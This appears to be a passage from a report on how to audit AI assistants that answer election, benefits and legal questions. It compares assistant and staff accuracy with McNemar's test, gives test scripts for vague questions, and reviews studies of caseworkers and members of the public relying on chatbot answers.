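In a matched comparison, the auditor asks the staff and the assistant the same questions, once each. Suppose there are 200 questions, ten for each of 20 counties. A caller phones the county's election office with a question and, on the same day, a tester types it into the assistant's app. Both follow the same description of an imaginary voter and reveal further facts only when asked. The caller should phone at the times when people use the assistant. If a third of them use it in the evening, a third of the calls should be made in the evening, even though the office has probably closed.

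The graders would recognize a phone transcript, so someone else first reduces each answer to a plain list of its claims and referrals. A second person checks the lists against the originals, in case the first cleaned up the assistants' answers more than the people's, or the reverse. The graders then compare the lists with the reference answers. The lists leave out how confident or friendly an answer sounded, so the auditor has to study that separately.

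All the numbers below are invented.

| | Staff right | Staff wrong or not reached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 130 | 40 | 170 |
| Assistant wrong | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 148 | 52 | 200 |

The assistant's accuracy is 170/200, or 85 percent, and the staff's is 148/200, or 74 percent. McNemar's test uses only the 58 questions that just one of them got right. If the two were equally accurate, each would be the only one right on about 29 of these. The test measures how far the actual split departs from that:

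χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c)

Here b is the number of questions only the assistant got right, and c is the number only the staff got right. The result is (40 − 18)²/58, or 8.3. A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time, and a value of 8.3 or more would do so less than 1 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 11-point difference runs from about 4 to 18 points.

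McNemar's test also works for two graders who mark the same answers. In 1989, GAO listened in on 577 of the IRS's test calls and disagreed with the IRS's grade on 60. GAO alone marked 38 of these correct, and the IRS alone marked the other 22 correct. GAO called the difference in overall accuracy statistically insignificant, but the test gives (38 − 22)²/60, or 4.3, just above the threshold for significance. GAO's published totals, 391 and 377 correct answers, differ by 14 rather than 16, which would put the result just below the threshold. Either way, the gap is under 3 percent of the calls and too small to matter much in practice.

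McNemar's test assumes the questions are independent. If one clerk answers all ten calls to a county and misunderstands the rules for mail ballots, several answers may be wrong for the same reason. The auditor should spread the calls over different days and shifts and use a version of the test that allows for similar results within a county.

The table behind the 11-point advantage also combines the staff's wrong answers with unanswered calls. Suppose that nobody picked up for 30 of the 52 questions the staff failed, and that the assistant got 26 of those 30 right. On the remaining 170 questions, the staff were right 148 times (87 percent) and the assistant 144 times (85 percent). Only the assistant was right on 14 of these and only the staff on 18, so McNemar's statistic is 0.5, which is no evidence of a difference. In that case, the assistant's whole advantage would come from always being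 available, and these counties would gain more correct answers by picking up every call than by eliminating every staff mistake.

The assistant could be more accurate overall and still mislead more people. The staff gave 22 wrong answers, while the assistant gave 30 if all its failures were wrong answers rather than referrals or refusals. A caller who gets no answer at least knows to look elsewhere. The auditor should therefore publish wrong answers and unanswered calls separately, along with the accuracy rates.

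Two hundred test calls in the last week before an election could make real voters wait. An agency that records its calls can avoid this by taking a random sample of real calls, removing personal details and asking an assistant the same questions. The IRS already samples recordings to check quality, so it would only need to put the callers' questions to an assistant and count the people who never got through, since they leave no recording.

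## What people do with the answer

Auditors grade what the assistant wrote, but whether a person votes or gets a benefit also depends on what they asked and what they did next. Suppose the assistant correctly tells the Nevada resident on October 27 that registration is still open to people with an accepted identity card. A resident who skims past the part about the card may still miss the chance to vote, although the auditor would grade the reply as correct. A wrong reply may do no harm if the resident checks the county's website before giving up.

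### How people ask

Many real users don't write the complete questions that auditors mostly ask. Kuk and Harasta (2025), in *LLMs & Legal Aid*, examined 3,847 questions that 1,252 people sent to GPT-4 in 2023 through the website of Frank Bold, a Czech legal group. Half of the questions were no longer than 117 characters, and some were a single word, such as "rent" or "divorce". Other people pasted in documents and whole e-mail histories.

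About 70 percent of the questions contained no facts about the user's situation. Many of these were complete anyway, because someone who asks what an easement is doesn't need to describe their land. But 1,349 questions asked for advice on what to do, and only 1,153 questions of any kind contained facts, so at least 196 requests for advice included no facts about the case. These counts are rough, because GPT-4o sorted the questions and nobody checked the results. The website also allowed no follow-up questions, so people may have written differently than they would to a chatbot.

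### The reference interview

Librarians deal with incomplete questions through the reference interview, a short conversation to find out what the patron needs. A librarian might begin with an open question, such as "What would you like to know about eviction?", and then ask about the place, the date and the kind of document. At the end, the librarian asks whether the answer was what the patron wanted, so either of them can notice a misunderstanding. The profession's *Guidelines for Behavioral Performance of Reference and Information Service Providers 2023* still cover these interviews.

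Shyness can get in the way of asking for help. In *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, a librarian describes people who stand at the desk and apologize for interrupting. People may be more open with an AI assistant. For *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people who had applied for food assistance and been rejected at least once. After trying a helper built on GPT-4o, some expected that people would share more with a machine because they would feel less watched. But being willing to share facts doesn't help people know which ones matter.

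Christensen and colleagues tested how student assistants at Brigham Young University's library reference desks handled questions in 1987. Library employees posing as patrons asked 75 questions, 15 of them much broader than the information they were pretending to need. The students asked for details all five times when the broad question was plainly vague, as in "I need information on Eskimos", but only five times out of ten when it sounded specific, as in "Where is your poetry?" Fifteen questions is a small sample, but AI assistants could plausibly show the same pattern, since a question that sounds complete has no obvious sign that something is missing.

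### Testing with a vague question

An auditor can write questions of both kinds. For a question that sounds specific, the tester might play a 30-year-old who has lost a job and asks, "whats the income limit for medicare". A reply that says only that Medicare eligibility has no income limit is true but useless, because this person almost certainly means Medicaid. A good reply explains the difference or asks the person's age.

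When a question is plainly vague, the tester needs a script for the rest of the conversation. In the example below, the tester plays a Nevada resident who has a passport but none of the accepted cards.

| What the assistant does | What the tester types |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | is it too late to register |
| Asks for the state | nevada |
| Asks for the county | washoe |
| Asks about identification | i have a passport |
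| Asks for something not in the script | not sure |
| Gives Nevada's rule without mentioning identification | ok so i can just do it online? |

The tester doesn't mention the passport unless asked. The last line gives the assistant a second chance to mention the accepted cards, but doesn't hint at the problem. To pass, the assistant must either list the accepted cards or ask about identification and then explain that a passport isn't accepted.

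The auditor should grade the first reply and the last one separately, because some people stop reading after the first. It also helps to record how many messages the conversation took. If it takes eight questions to get the right answer from an assistant, many real users may give up before then.

A fixed script makes the comparison fair by giving every assistant the same information. But the tester's replies are always clear and true, while real people misread questions, guess at their income or lose patience.

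### The caseworker experiment

Gosciak and colleagues tested how much an assistant's answers help people who have to decide whether to believe them. Their 770 questions on California's food assistance rules each describe an invented client and offer four or five answers. For 25 of the questions, the correct answer depends on the client's details. For example, a client over 60 who receives Social Security can deduct the cost of traveling to a medical appointment, but a 40-year-old without a disability can't.

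Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles each answered 45 multiple-choice questions from a pool of 89. The researchers asked them not to use Google or a chatbot. Thirty-one caseworkers worked without help. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question, and the researchers decided in advance what share of each person's suggestions would be correct. GPT-4o and a smaller version of it had written the suggestions. For each question, experts helped pick the most helpful correct suggestion and the most plausible wrong one, if any were wrong.

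| Suggestions | Caseworkers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% correct | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% correct | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% correct | 51 | 76% |

Even the worst suggestions helped on average, because caseworkers alone got only half of these questions right. But the gains leveled off, and the best suggestions raised scores only three points over the middle group, a difference that could be chance. On hard questions, caseworkers whose suggestions were all correct still scored only 65 percent.

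Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and attribute it to a lack of trust. But the caseworkers had little basis for knowing which suggestions to trust, so it was sensible to doubt some of them. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and they followed its suggestions about as often when it was poor as when it was good.

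Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, which caseworkers usually got right on their own. The experiment's results also show how accurate a chatbot must be before it does more good than harm. If n is the caseworkers' score without a suggestion, c their score with a correct one and w their score with a wrong one, the break-even accuracy is

a = (n − w)/(c − w)

The table applies this to the 35 questions that some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion.

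| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

Caseworkers would have done slightly better on hard questions with a chatbot that was right one time in five, but worse on easy questions with one that was right three times in four. The calculation assumes that a chatbot's overall reliability doesn't change how people react to its suggestions, which fits the steady rate at which they followed them. The 81 percent figure is very approximate because it rests on only four easy questions.

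Two wrong answers can do very different amounts of damage even when the stakes are the same. If nearly every clerk knows the registration deadline, an assistant that gets it wrong can mislead a clerk who would have been right. A wrong answer about medical travel changes little if hardly anyone knows the rule. To tell which case applies, an auditor has to measure how often people answer each question correctly without the assistant.

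The experiment's questions were deliberately hard, so 49 percent is not the caseworkers' usual accuracy. At work, they could have looked up the rule, which might have exposed some wrong suggestions, but they would also have had to write the questions themselves. A chatbot that the company Nava built for such caseworkers answered 85 percent of the 89 questions correctly with the answer options and 76 percent without them. About 37 percent of the participants failed an attention check, but they didn't score significantly worse than the rest.

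### When the public uses an assistant

The caseworkers received a finished answer to a complete question. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested people who had to get the answer from the chatbot themselves. Online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral scenarios, and earned ten cents for each correct answer. They could ask GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B whatever they liked. On mathematics, people with GPT-4o did better than people working alone but worse than GPT-4o by itself.

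To see what went wrong, Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 trials on its own. In more than 300 conversations about these questions, the person still submitted a wrong answer. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36 percent of those conversations, a wrong answer in 21 percent, and no clear answer in 43 percent. Most of these people had not copied the question closely, and many had left out something essential. So the trouble usually began with how people asked the question, whereas the caseworkers struggled to decide which answers to believe.

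GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama when the models worked alone, but people using GPT-4o were only five to nine points more accurate than people using Llama. An audit with complete questions may therefore exaggerate how much the public would gain by switching to the top-ranked assistant.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical cases and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. On their own, three language models named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35 percent of the time, and did no better than people who used any other source they chose.

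Both experiments used models from 2024, and newer assistants may be better at asking for missing facts. The most similar civic studies were by UK AISI, which tested knowledge of political issues, and Stanford Impact Labs, which reported what voters thought of an AI guide. Neither tested whether people ended up knowing the right deadline or correctly understanding their eligibility.

This would be fairly easy to test. An auditor could describe the Nevada resident's situation to volunteers, let them question an assistant in their own words, and then ask, "What is the last day you can register, and what will you need?" The auditor could grade both the assistant's replies and the volunteers' answers against the same reference answer. If the assistant is right 90 percent of the time and the volunteers 60 percent, fixing the assistant's remaining errors will not be enough.

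It would be cheaper to have a language model play the user, as Vals AI did when it simulated a food assistance applicant. But Chang and colleagues found that simulated users were too competent and that tests using them greatly overestimated how well real people would do. Training the simulator on real conversations raised the correlation between its predictions and people's accuracy on each question from 0.41 to 0.63. An auditor who uses simulated users should therefore compare them with real ones on at least part of the test.

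### From an answer to a vote or a benefit

Even a person who understands the answer may not check it or act on it. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues studied 153 Reddit posts by people who had used AI for a real legal matter (*Credible, Not Always Correct*, 2026). Only 17.3 percent mentioned checking the advice against another model, an official source or a professional, though others may have checked without saying so. One person relied on a court address that the AI had invented and nearly failed to deliver legal papers to the defendant.

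The posts also show why a good outcome is weak evidence of a correct answer. One landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving a formal letter that AI had helped write. The letter may have stated the law correctly, or the landlord may have given in because it looked like a lawyer's work. Owens and colleagues put the ratio of good to bad outcomes at roughly 20 to 1, but their breakdown by type of opponent implies about 53 good outcomes and 5 bad ones, which is closer to 10 to 1. Both ratios are probably too high, because people like to post about winning.

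With benefits, there are more steps between the answer and the money. An applicant for food assistance has to collect documents, complete an interview and later prove again that they qualify. Jo and colleagues cite research in which 27 percent of people who probably qualified but didn't take part in the program named stigma as a barrier. A correct answer about income limits won't remove that stigma. In the same research, many eligible people wrongly believed they didn't qualify, and some may never ask an assistant.

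Staff may not use even a good tool much. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week trial of Nava's chatbot with 61 caseworkers. About 65 percent of those with access used it, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week, and use declined over time. The report's headline claim is that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by an estimated 40 percent. This seems to be the relative rise from 49 to about 70 percent in an experiment where the researchers themselves set the accuracy of the suggestions, so it doesn't measure the chatbot's effect on accuracy in those offices.

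An audit of answers can't count lost votes. At Gardner's rate of 5.9 percent, about 590 of every 10,000 people who asked would have received an answer that could mislead them about when or how to vote. If a third of them acted on it without checking, and half of those would otherwise have voted, the errors would have prevented about 98 votes. If both shares were nine in ten, the errors would have prevented about 478. The audit can't show which figure is closer, and it doesn't count the people who voted only because an assistant correctly told them they still could.

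Follow-up data could narrow this range. A week after users ask an election question, a company could ask those who consent whether they registered and whether they checked the answer elsewhere. In a stronger design, researchers would randomly offer people either an assistant or a link to the election office, then check who voted using turnout records, which are generally public in the United States. The effect would probably be small, though, and researchers would need about 37,500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in turnout from 60 to 61 percent.

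For benefits, researchers could use agency records, with applicants' permission. They should track how many eligible people received the benefit and how many ineligible people avoided a pointless application. Counting applications alone would be less informative, because the correct answer will sometimes be that the person doesn't qualify.
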